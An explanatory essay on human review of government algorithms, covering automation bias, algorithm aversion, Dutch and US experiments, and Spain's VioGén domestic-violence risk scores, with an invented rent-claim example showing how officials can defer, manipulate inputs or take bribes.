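# Human review of algorithmic decisions in government: deference, gaming and corruption

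## How officials and algorithms share a decision, and how review can fail

Public bodies use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, which defendants are released before trial and which families a social worker visits. An algorithm here is any fixed procedure that a computer runs to score or sort cases or recommend decisions. Some are machine-learning models trained on past cases, but many are just tables of points that a clerk could add up on paper. The official sees a recommendation, which may be a score, a risk level or a proposed decision. In human review, an official examines the recommendation before it takes effect and has the power to change it. An override is a decision by that official that differs from the recommendation.

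Governments add human review because they expect officials to catch the algorithm's errors. They also want to preserve discretion, an official's lawful freedom to choose between outcomes, so that a decision can fit circumstances no rule foresaw. Review makes algorithms easier to defend to a public that distrusts them, and in some places the law requires it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for such oversight. It found that they assume people can do the job, but few test that assumption. Green reads most of the research as suggesting that people cannot, in which case the policies make faulty algorithms look respectable and shift blame onto junior staff.

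Human review can make an algorithm more acceptable to the public but its decisions less accurate. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave 292 people a prediction task and let them choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the option to adjust its advice raised that preference by 7 percentage points. But participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate, and the option to adjust lowered the accuracy of the decisions. Results from an online task may not carry over to a benefits office, but they suggest that an agency that adds review mainly to win consent risks making less accurate decisions.

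### One claim and five points of control

Suppose a tenant called Mara applies to her city for help with the rent. The city's algorithm is a points table. A monthly income under €1,000 earns 30 points, and one from €1,000 to €1,400 earns 15. Each child adds 10 points, and rent above 40% of income adds 20. A caseworker adds from 0 to 10 points for the poor condition of the current home. The algorithm recommends payment at 60 points or more and refusal below that. Mara has two children, pays €500 in rent and earned an average of €1,050 a month over the last quarter. The caseworker gives her flat 3 points. She scores 58, so the algorithm recommends refusal.

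The clerk who entered Mara's data could have changed that result. Mara's hours vary, and last month she earned only €980. If the clerk had entered last month's pay instead of the average, her recorded income would have fallen into the lower band, her score would have risen to 73 and the algorithm would have recommended payment. Officials who handled the case later might never know that the clerk had a choice.

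The case is then assigned to a reviewer. If one reviewer often overrides the algorithm and another rarely does, a manager who chooses between them for Mara's claim can influence the outcome without changing the file.

The algorithm's settings, here the points and the threshold of 60, are a third point of control, and changing them affects the most claims. If managers lower the threshold to 55, Mara's claim and every other claim that scores between 55 and 59 become payable. Her file would not show that the threshold had changed.

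The reviewer can also override the proposed decision. In Mara's case, the reviewer sees 58 points and a proposed refusal, but also a letter from her employer cutting her hours from next month. The points table has no field for the letter, but the reviewer can take it into account and approve the payment.

If the reviewer refuses, Mara can appeal, and another official or a tribunal looks at the case again. An appeal usually comes after the decision has taken effect, so it falls outside human review as defined above, but it is the last chance for a person to change the result. Appeals mostly correct decisions that wrongly take away a benefit, because people who wrongly receive one have no reason to complain.

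Deference, anticipation and input manipulation occur at different points in this process. Deference occurs at the override stage, when the reviewer lets the recommendation stand instead of forming a separate judgment. Anticipation occurs before any recommendation exists, when an official shapes an assessment to match or steer the one that is coming. A caseworker who knows the threshold and thinks Mara deserves help might rate her flat at 5 rather than 3, which brings her score to exactly 60. Another who expects a refusal and does not want to argue with it might mark the flat down. Input manipulation means changing the data so that the algorithm returns the result the official wants, for example by recording a third child who does not exist. It can be hard to distinguish from anticipation because a flat's rating, unlike the number of children, has no single correct value. Managers can also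 manipulate the settings, which changes the recommendation for everyone at once.

A reviewer at the override stage would struggle to notice any of this earlier conduct, because once the caseworker has raised Mara's score to 60, the screen shows a recommendation to pay and the file is consistent with it.

### Automation bias

Psychologists studied deference to computers in aircraft well before governments worried about it in welfare offices. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) uses the term for the errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively searching for information. These include commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt without checking it or despite contrary evidence, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

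Skitka's *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA, describes an experiment that separated the effect of an automated aid from ordinary inattention. Eighty students ran simulated flights in which they tracked a target, reported positions on a map and responded to gauges. Half had the aid, which announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid was fallible but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

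Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided group also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, an error the other group could not make, even though the correct reading was on their screen. Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid prevented more errors than it caused.

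Professional training did not stop pilots from deferring to a false automated alert. Aviation Today (2000) reported on simulated flights in which the alert system falsely indicated an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, though the same pilots later said in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, two-person crews made as many omission and commission errors as people working alone, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference. Teaching participants about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six under the normal training to 2.59, but did not reduce omission errors. A weaker sense of responsibility may partly explain the errors. In the experiment with 80 students, those who felt that the aid had relieved them of the task made more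 errors of both kinds. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) raises the similar possibility that officials may follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility.

In Mara's case, a reviewer would make a commission error by refusing her because the system recommends it, without reading the employer's letter in the file. An omission error can occur only with a system that raises alerts. If the city's software flags claims for undeclared income, a reviewer may stop checking unflagged claims for it.

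More recent work finds the same tendency with newer tools. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) simulated a public-sector decision in which participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and incorrect support shifted their judgments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort. Many offices create the same asymmetry by letting officials accept a suggestion with one click but requiring a written justification to override it.

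Better algorithms do not solve the problem and may make it worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of US military cadets with the general public, cites a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen two hundred sound recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

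Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argued that calling such errors "over-reliance" assumes a cause. Several mechanisms can lead people to miss the same problem, and more training, the usual remedy, does not address all of them.

### Aversion and justified reliance

People also err in the opposite direction, rejecting an algorithm's advice even where it is more accurate than their own judgment. This is called algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether a human's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their pay. The model was more accurate in every study. The human forecasters' average error was 15 to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90 to 97% larger in a task about airline passengers. Participants who had watched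 the model work, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had watched it beat the human. Seeing a person make larger mistakes did not consistently reduce confidence in the person.

Those participants had the same data as the model, so they had little reason to think they knew better. Officials often do have a reason. For example, the reviewer who pays Mara because of her employer's letter is using evidence the algorithm never received, so the override is not a sign of aversion. A reviewer may also be deferential in some cases and averse in others. Researchers use the term "selective adherence" for following advice more readily because it matches a stereotype or prior belief.

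Justified reliance lies between these failures. It means following a recommendation because one has checked it, or because the algorithm's record in similar cases is better than one's own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, adopts a stricter definition, under which people must be able to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. By that definition, someone who accepts everything from an excellent system is merely complying, however good the results. But results also matter to a government, and an official who accepts every recommendation can get better results than one who tries to judge which are right.

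### What the acceptance rate hides

Suppose an algorithm makes 10,000 recommendations in a year on claims like Mara's, each either to pay or to refuse, and 800 are wrong. Reviewers override 500 recommendations, correcting 200 wrong ones but replacing 300 right ones with wrong decisions.

| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 8,900 (correct decision) | 600 (error remains) | 9,500 |
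| Reviewer overrides | 300 (new error) | 200 (error corrected) | 500 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The final decisions contain 600 + 300 = 900 errors. Without review there would have been 800, so review added 100.

These reviewers choose better than chance, since their 500 overrides include 200 wrong recommendations and a random 500 would include about 40. They still increase the number of errors, because with only two possible outcomes an override helps only if the recommendation was wrong. If a share *p* of the overrides falls on wrong recommendations, review changes the number of errors by 500 × (1 − 2*p*). Here *p* is 0.4, so review adds 100 errors. Review reduces errors only when more than half of all overrides are corrections, which is a hard standard to meet when 92% of recommendations are already right.

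*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from a language model. The listings were chosen so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials: it was wrong in 9.7% of trials and right in 20.8%. If they had accepted all of it, 25% of their decisions would have been wrong, but about 36% were. The participants were ordinary car buyers paid a flat fee, so the results are weak evidence about trained officials, but they show that the invented pattern is plausible.

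The same experiment shows that people can make more correct decisions while becoming worse at catching wrong advice. When the researchers displayed separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, the share of correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because participants agreed with the advice more often. However, they overrode only 35.4% of wrong advice, down from 43.8%. Schöffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue for distinguishing reliance from decision quality for this kind of reason.

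Agencies often know only the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers leave unchanged. This rate doesn't show whether review helps. The invented office's rate of 95% would be the same with anywhere from 300 final errors, if all 500 overrides had been corrections, to 1,300, if none had been.

It does not establish automation bias either. Reviewers accepted 600 wrong recommendations, but in some of those cases the file may have contained no sign of a mistake, and in others the reviewer would have reached the same wrong answer without a computer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a count of accepted advice includes both real reliance and cases where the person already agreed. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids this, where the data allow, by looking only at people whose first judgment differed from the AI's and counting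 how often they switched to the AI's answer when it was right and when it was wrong. To do the same, an agency would need to record its reviewers' judgments before they saw the recommendations, and to know which recommendations were wrong, for instance by planting test cases with a known error. The table also counts all errors equally, although refusing rent money to a family entitled to it may do far more harm than paying a family that is not.

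### A correction that is for sale

A reviewer who has the power to correct decisions can also take bribes to change them. The same reviewer who can turn Mara's refusal into a payment because of a letter could do so for another claimant in exchange for €200. Human review restores some of the discretion that made governments uneasy and partly led them to adopt algorithms. Green describes this unease as a fear of biased or arbitrary treatment by unelected officials.

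Corruption is hard to find in the four cells. If a claimant who was not entitled to the money paid for an override, it is counted among the 300 new errors, along with honest mistakes. If the claimant was entitled, and the reviewer demanded a bribe to correct a wrong refusal, the override is counted among the 200 corrections and improves the accuracy figures. A clerk who takes a bribe to enter a false income leaves even less evidence. The algorithm processes the figure correctly, the reviewer finds that the recommendation fits the file, and the case is counted as an acceptance.

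Abolishing the override would not end the trade, because the clerk would still enter the income and managers would still set the threshold. Mara would have to rely on an appeal, because no reviewer could act on the employer's letter.

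## Experiments with Dutch civil servants: do they trust an algorithm more than a colleague?

Pilots and students who monitor instruments do a different job from an official who decides a case. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested whether automation bias appears in an administrative decision, using three survey experiments in the Netherlands. The first two involved 605 and 904 citizens, and the third involved 1,345 civil servants.

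Earlier experiments on risk scores for defendants had compared people who received an algorithm's advice with people who received none. A difference between those groups might come from respect for expert advice in general, or for numbers, rather than for algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore gave everyone a numerical score, but told half of them that it came from an algorithm and the other half that it came from human consultants.

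### The task

Each participant acted as a board member of a fictional Dutch high school that could keep only two of three teachers who had finished a trial year. Real Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so citizens could plausibly make such a decision.

A table gave two pieces of evidence about each teacher. One was a short written assessment by a human resources (HR) officer, which was positive, mixed or negative. The other was a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well she would perform. The researchers made up the three teachers' scores, which were 4, 6 and 8. Participants read that such scores had proved 95% accurate, whether the supposed source was a machine-learning algorithm or the consultants.

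The two pieces of evidence always conflicted. The teacher who scored 4 never had the negative written assessment, so anyone who dropped her had to disregard the HR officer's better opinion of her. The researchers counted dropping her as following the score. They modelled the dilemma on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite a good reputation.

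### Few people followed the score

| Study | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58 to 1.58) |
| 2: 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75 to 1.80) |
| 3: 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34 to 0.83) |

The odds of following the score are the share of people who followed it divided by the share who did not. In study 3, the odds were 4.8/95.2 for the algorithm and 8.6/91.4 for the consultants, an odds ratio of 0.54. A ratio of 1 would mean that the source made no difference.

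Citizens followed the algorithm and the consultants at similar rates. With both citizen samples combined, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the consultants, an odds ratio of 1.07 with an interval from 0.77 to 1.48. If 10.5% of people follow a consultant, that interval corresponds to between about 8% and 15% following an algorithm. The data make a large preference for algorithms unlikely, but don't rule out one of three or four percentage points. The civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants.

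In every group, most participants followed the opinion of the HR officer, the closest equivalent to a colleague in this task. Between 77% and 89% dropped the teacher with the negative written assessment.

It is harder to say whether they were right to disregard the score. The task had no correct answer, and a person who believed the 95% figure could reasonably have followed the score. Citizens disregarded the consultants just as often, which counts against reading the results as algorithm aversion. They seem to have distrusted a bare number that contradicted a written account, whatever its source. The comparison also cannot measure automation bias directly, because people can show that bias without trusting a machine more than a person, and no score in this task was demonstrably wrong.

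### Selective adherence

In study 2 the researchers also varied the name of the teacher who scored 4. Half the participants saw a typical Dutch surname and half saw "El Amrani", which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dropped the teacher when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had the Dutch one. The researchers had predicted this selective adherence.

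The evidence for this effect is weak. The odds ratio was 1.50, with an interval from 0.95 to 2.40, which includes 1 (no effect). The result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered their prediction in advance, which makes a one-sided test defensible, but the usual two-sided test gives p = 0.083. Among participants who had demonstrably read the task properly, the difference was smaller (9.5% against 7%) and not significant.

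The algorithm also did not make the bias worse, although the researchers had expected it to. When the score came from consultants, the Moroccan name raised the share who dropped the teacher from 6.2% to 12.9%. When the score came from the algorithm, the share rose only from 10.6% to 11.6%. The difference between these increases could be due to chance (p = 0.147), so it does not show that algorithms reduce prejudice.

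The civil servants in study 3 did the reverse. They dropped the low-scoring teacher in 5.0% of cases when she had the Moroccan name, compared with 8.3% when she had the Dutch name (odds ratio 0.57, interval 0.35 to 0.91). Summaries of the research sometimes omit this result. VU Amsterdam's project page, *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?*, presents only selective adherence as the finding.

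### Did the childcare benefits scandal make officials wary?

The Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm to flag applications for childcare benefits as high-risk, and nationality was one of its criteria. Employees then reviewed the flagged applications by hand, but the authority still wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and ordered them to repay as much as tens of thousands of euros. Some went bankrupt, and some families broke up. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory.

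A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned in mid-January 2021. The survey of civil servants began on 2 February. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal best explains why these officials avoided relying on the algorithm and spared the Moroccan-Dutch teacher.

There is some evidence that the scandal made civil servants reluctant to follow the algorithm. A third of them named it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. The 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms were not significantly less likely to follow the algorithm (6.9%) than the consultants (8.8%, p = 0.431).

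That comparison is weaker than it looks. The less informed officials also followed the algorithm less often than the consultants, and a group of 498 is too small to detect a modest difference. If the two sources were split evenly among them, the better informed officials must have followed the algorithm about 3.6% of the time and the consultants about 8.5%. The gap would then be roughly five percentage points among officials who knew about government algorithms and two among those who did not. So few people followed any score that this difference between the groups could easily be chance.

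A larger difficulty is that studies 2 and 3 differed in both participants and date. A survey of officials before the scandal, or of citizens after it, would have helped to separate the effects of these two changes. Professional training might have made civil servants less prejudiced than citizens, though Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt it because other researchers have documented discrimination by trained officials. Civil servants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially on a survey panel linked to the government.

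A wish to appear unprejudiced does not fully explain the results, because even when all three teachers had Dutch names, 5.9% of the civil servants followed the algorithm and 10.7% followed the consultants. The most obvious explanation for their greater wariness of algorithms is that the government had just fallen over a scandal involving one. But the scandal may have changed only the answers they were willing to give in a survey, and one survey cannot show how long the effect lasted.

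### What a vignette leaves out

A vignette, a short invented case of this kind, isolates one cause well. Participants were randomly assigned to read "algorithm" or "consultants", so the label explains any systematic difference between the groups. But the design also removes conditions that might make officials defer.

In the teacher task, the contrary evidence was in the same small table as the score. The reviewer of Mara's rent claim would have to find her employer's letter in the file, perhaps with forty other claims waiting. The participants also had nothing to lose, whereas an official who overrides a high risk score may have to explain the decision if someone is later hurt.

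The participants also encountered the algorithm only once. They had read that it was 95% accurate but had not seen it be right for months. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this may be why their results differ from those in aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable automation every day, and they warn that deference could grow as officials gain experience. Spanish police, who routinely use a computer's assessment of the danger to victims of domestic violence, usually keep its score.

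Officials may work differently in a study than on the job, and a trial in Colorado gives a rare measure of the difference. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had eight adjudicators of unemployment claims draft follow-up questions for past cases, with a language model's help in some weeks and without it in others. On average, the model did not clearly improve speed or quality. Agency reviewers then compared the unaided drafts with the questions the agency had originally sent, without knowing which were which. They preferred the unaided drafts in 56% of comparisons and the original questions in 26%. The researchers suggest that this may be because the volunteers were unusually skilled, had no backlog to clear, or took more care while being watched. Any of these could also make officials in an experiment look more independent of an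 algorithm than they are at work.

### What practitioners describe and what they do

Interviews can cover the training, colleagues and past mistakes that a vignette omits. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 children's services practitioners about three tools, one in the United States and two in the United Kingdom. One tool applied fixed rules and the other two used machine learning. Nine practitioners described combining the tool with their own judgment, five described ignoring it and one deferred to it, with two people counted in two groups. One of the nine said a very high risk score would make her go back over a case she had planned to close, though it might not change her mind.

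The one instance of deference involved the simple rule-based tool. The practitioner first told Snow that even five warning flags would not guide her decision. Snow then described a case in which the tool raised five flags about a child the practitioner had met and found no reason to worry about, and the practitioner said she would investigate immediately. Snow suspects the reason was caution more than automation bias, since missing a case of abuse is so serious. Still, the contradiction between the practitioner's two answers is a reason to be cautious about self-reports, because people may not know how much a recommendation influences them until they have a case in front of them.

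The interviews have other limits. Two of the four sites had not yet begun to use their tool in everyday work, so the practitioners there were partly guessing. Training may also explain why deference was rare, since one practitioner recalled being told not to base decisions solely on the tool. Several practitioners feared that deference would come once the tools were routine.

Deference does not seem inevitable under real working conditions, though. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised experiment in an American child protection agency, where teams of about five decided which reported families to investigate. For some of the 4,681 reports in the trial, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that a statistical model calculated from past records. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions but did not follow it mechanically, and they did not investigate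 high-scoring children more often than before. Injury-related hospital admissions fell by 21% among the children whose teams had access to the score. These workers had little time and the stakes were high, but they had details of the current allegation that the model lacked, and they discussed each case with colleagues.

### Low acceptance can still change decisions

A larger experiment with professionals also found low acceptance, but the algorithm still affected whom they chose. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, led the work. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants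 were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

One group chose without help. A second had a "fair" algorithm that ignored gender and nationality. A third had a "generic" one that used both and gave men and Germans higher grades. The researchers told the third group that relying on the algorithm might lead them to discriminate.

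The professionals followed the two algorithms equally often. Even when one applicant's grade was well above the other's, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion.

The recommendations still shifted the outcome. Professionals without an algorithm tended to favour women. Those with the fair algorithm showed no gender preference, while those with the generic one discriminated against women. Reviewers can therefore reject much of an algorithm's advice and still absorb its bias. The Commission's summary of the study (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it had no condition in which the algorithm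 chose alone, so it cannot show how much discrimination the professionals removed.

It also complicates the idea of selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic algorithm more when it matched their preferences and overrode the fair one to suit themselves. But their analysis found that personal preferences had about the same influence with either algorithm as with none. The professionals seem to have brought their usual biases to the task, and the algorithm's grades shifted the results in one direction or the other. This could happen even if they weren't using the algorithm as an excuse to discriminate.

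*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found that Dutch police officers also trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. Officers who judge advice this way may catch an algorithm's mistakes but will rarely use its advice to correct their own.

### When wrong advice does mislead

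Caseworkers in Los Angeles were much easier to mislead. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 of them 45 multiple-choice questions about eligibility for food stamps. The caseworkers came from nonprofits that help people apply, so they did not decide claims. A control group of 31 answered alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% of them were correct, depending on the participant.

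The suggestions helped on average, raising accuracy to about 70%. But participants who saw a wrong suggestion were about 18 percentage points less accurate than the control group, which scored 38% on the same questions. The drop was largest on the easy questions, from 75% to about 30%, but its exact size is uncertain because the comparison included only four easy questions.

The same caseworkers also ignored good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they still got only 65% of the hard questions right. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its true accuracy (0.04). They reported following it about 70% of the time, and the rate did not vary significantly with its quality or rise as the test went on. That is some evidence against the idea that deference grows with exposure, although a 45-question test cannot show what happens over months of use. In practice,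 people may lose interest. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of the caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles during which use tended to decline.

How advice is presented may matter as much as whether it is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a 2026 experiment, 46 physicians answered medical questions first alone and then with a language model's advice. Physicians whose first answer was right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. Gosciak and colleagues propose adding quotations from policy documents so that caseworkers can check the chatbot's answers, but the physicians' results suggest that some people will see a source and decide they don't need to check.

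The Dutch and Californian results differ partly because participants had different evidence. The Dutch participants could see an HR officer's opinion that contradicted the score, while the Californian caseworkers had only their own knowledge of complicated rules, and many were unsure of it. Yet lack of knowledge cannot fully explain the difference, because most people in the control group could answer the easy questions unaided. People may be less likely to follow a wrong algorithm when they see written evidence for the right answer than when they only know it themselves.

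The experiments also made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm's advice with the same advice from a person, while Gosciak and colleagues compared a chatbot's wrong suggestions with no suggestion at all. Because no caseworker in Los Angeles received the same wrong answer from a supervisor, we don't know whether a supervisor would have misled them just as often.

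## Spain's VioGén: police who keep the computer's risk score

Since 2007, police in most of Spain have used an algorithm called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. Officers review each risk score and reportedly leave about 95% of them unchanged. Critics treat that rate as evidence of the kind of deference that was rare among the Dutch civil servants. The figure comes from real cases and from officers who use the system every day, but it is hard to establish why they keep a score.

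### How police score a case

When a woman reports an assault, an officer interviews her and completes a form with 35 risk indicators, including whether the man used a weapon or has shown suicidal behaviour. VioGén adds up the indicators present, giving some more weight than others, and converts the total into a risk level. It works much like the points table for Mara's rent claim and does not use machine learning.

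The thresholds between levels reflect a policy choice. According to *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, the developers of an earlier version of the form wanted to miss few women in real danger while keeping the number at each level proportionate to the protection police could provide. The Interior Ministry keeps the exact formula secret.

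Until 2025 there were five levels, and most women were at the bottom two.

| Risk level | Share of active cases, 2021 | Police must reassess within |
|---|---|---|
| Not appreciated (negligible) | 45.3% | 90 days |
| Low | 41.8% | 60 days |
| Medium | 12.0% | 30 days |
| High | 0.8% | 7 days |
| Extreme | 0.02% | 72 hours |

The risk level determines how much protection a woman gets. A 2024 New York Times investigation, reprinted by The Star, reported that women with low scores mainly received follow-up calls. Higher scores brought patrols and tracking of the aggressor, and an extreme score could bring 24-hour surveillance. Morondo Taramundi (2025) explains in *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio* that police must apply the measures attached to each level. Judges also see the score but may disregard it.

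Officers may raise the risk level but not lower it. The current protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), keeps this rule and lets them raise the level when they see signs of danger that the form's indicators do not reflect. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case that does not fit the rule. The algorithm scored a woman as low risk, and officers then recorded her risk as "not appreciated", a lower level, without further enquiries. In September 2020 a court held the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect her properly. The officers may have broken the rule or worked under an earlier one.

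Since 2019 VioGén has also calculated the risk of a lethal attack. When that risk is high, the system raises the case's risk level before the officer sees a result.

### A figure from 2014

The 95% figure is older than many accounts suggest. Sanz Gallardo's *AI that suggests solutions* credits it to the Eticas audit, but Eticas took it from a 2014 work by Jorge Zurita Bayona. Zurita Bayona also contributed to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book by VioGén's developers González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, so the number did not originate with the system's critics. Eticas could not have calculated it, because the ministry refused its request for the original data and the auditors had to work from interviews and from public records of women who had been killed.

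Officials gave the New York Times the same figure in 2024, but the article does not give the years or number of cases covered. If the figure comes from the 2014 work, it predates the current form and the calculation for lethal attacks. That calculation now makes some of the upward corrections that officers previously had to make, which could have raised or lowered the acceptance rate.

Eticas also writes in one passage that 95% of officers kept the score, but the figure in its source is for cases. A 95% acceptance rate could mean that every officer raised one score in twenty, or that a few officers raised many scores and the rest raised none. Only the second pattern would suggest that most officers had stopped reviewing.

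### Low scores before an attack

According to ministry figures in The Star, about 8% of women scored as negligible risk and 14% of those scored as low risk later reported further harm. The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women killed by partners or former partners after a VioGén assessment. VioGén had scored 55 of them (56%) as negligible or low risk.

Some later articles, including Sanz Gallardo's, give this as 55 of 247. The 247 are all the women killed since 2007 after an assessment, and the ministry would not disclose their scores. Using 247 as the denominator lowers the share to 22% and assumes that the 149 women whose scores are unknown all scored medium or higher.

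The scores still appear to have some value, even though 55 of the 98 women killed were at the bottom two levels. Most victims had low scores because most women in the system did: about 83% of active cases in 2024 were at those levels. If the scores had no connection with danger, about 81 of the 98 women would be expected to come from them. By this rough comparison, a woman at medium risk or above was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman below it, even though she had more protection.

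The ministry defends the system on similar grounds. It told the New York Times that about 0.03% of the 814,000 women in the system had been killed, too few to predict accurately, and that some were killed more than a year after their first assessment or by a different partner. It also credits VioGén with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15%. That before-and-after comparison cannot separate the algorithm's effect from the effects of other changes since 2007, such as new laws and more police protection.

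The stronger argument is that these killings are rare and therefore hard to predict. Martínez, García and colleagues estimate that around 16 women a year are killed after reporting a partner, and that the calculation for lethal attacks would flag about 13 of them at best. In 2024 it was flagging an average of nearly 11,000 cases. An attentive officer would also struggle to pick out the few cases that end in a killing, so a killing after a low score does not prove that the officer should have raised the score.

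When police accept a score that is too low, they may have already failed in gathering information. Lobna Hemid reported her husband in January 2022 after he beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén scored her as low risk, the police accepted the score, and seven weeks later he killed her. According to The Star, a police report noted that she was tired and wanted to end the interview. Neighbours, who had heard her screams, said police never interviewed them. An officer who checked the score against the police file would not have found what the neighbours knew.

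### Does 95% acceptance show automation bias?

As in the rent example, the acceptance rate alone cannot show automation bias. With VioGén it is also a poor measure of agreement, because officers can raise the score but not lower it. Suppose they think the algorithm is wrong in 10% of cases, half of them too high and half too low. They can correct only the scores that are too low, so they accept 95% of scores but agree with only 90%. The developers designed VioGén to overestimate danger so that it would miss fewer women. Martínez Garay (2025) reports in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* that fewer than 20% of women scored as medium risk or above suffer another attack. Protection probably prevents some attacks, but many of these scores must be too high, and officers have to accept them.

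Officers also use judgment before any score appears. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that almost every indicator requires it, for example when they decide whether a man's jealousy is extreme. An officer who is worried about a woman can resolve doubtful answers in favour of more protection, then accept a score that already reflects that worry. The current protocol also lets police complete the form repeatedly for up to 72 hours, and only the last version counts. This is meant to reduce the number of unknown answers, but an officer who sees a low score could also change an answer to raise the risk level without overriding the score.

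The remaining acceptances could have several other explanations. The simplest is that the scores are usually reasonable. In a 2016 study that Martínez Garay reviews, police followed 407 cases for three months. Only 3 of the 211 women with negligible scores reported another attack, compared with 17 of the 196 with higher scores. An officer with no special information would have had little reason to raise most of the negligible scores. But unlike an override in the rent example, raising a score can be worthwhile even if it usually proves unnecessary, because extra police checks do much less harm than a missed attack.

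Officers may also be too busy to look for reasons to disagree. A police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Eticas cites a 2020 report that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload, though Eticas had no data of its own on this.

Fear of blame could lead officers either to keep the score or to raise it. Morondo Taramundi suggests that officers without enough training will use the system to shield themselves from responsibility. But an officer who fears blame for a death could get more protection by raising the risk level, since nobody could then accuse them of ignoring a danger. Fear would produce a high acceptance rate only if officers expect more trouble for changing the score than for keeping it.

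Finally, an officer may think a score is too low but keep it because the station has no one to do the work a higher score would require. Raising a case from low to medium commits colleagues to compulsory measures and a new assessment every 30 days. Keeping the low score for this reason rations protection, and the officer might do the same if a human colleague had assigned the score.

These explanations predict different patterns in data that the police could collect.

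| Reason for keeping a low score | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| The score is usually reasonable | Officers who rate the case before seeing the score mostly choose the same level |
| Lack of time | The same officers raise fewer scores when they have more cases |
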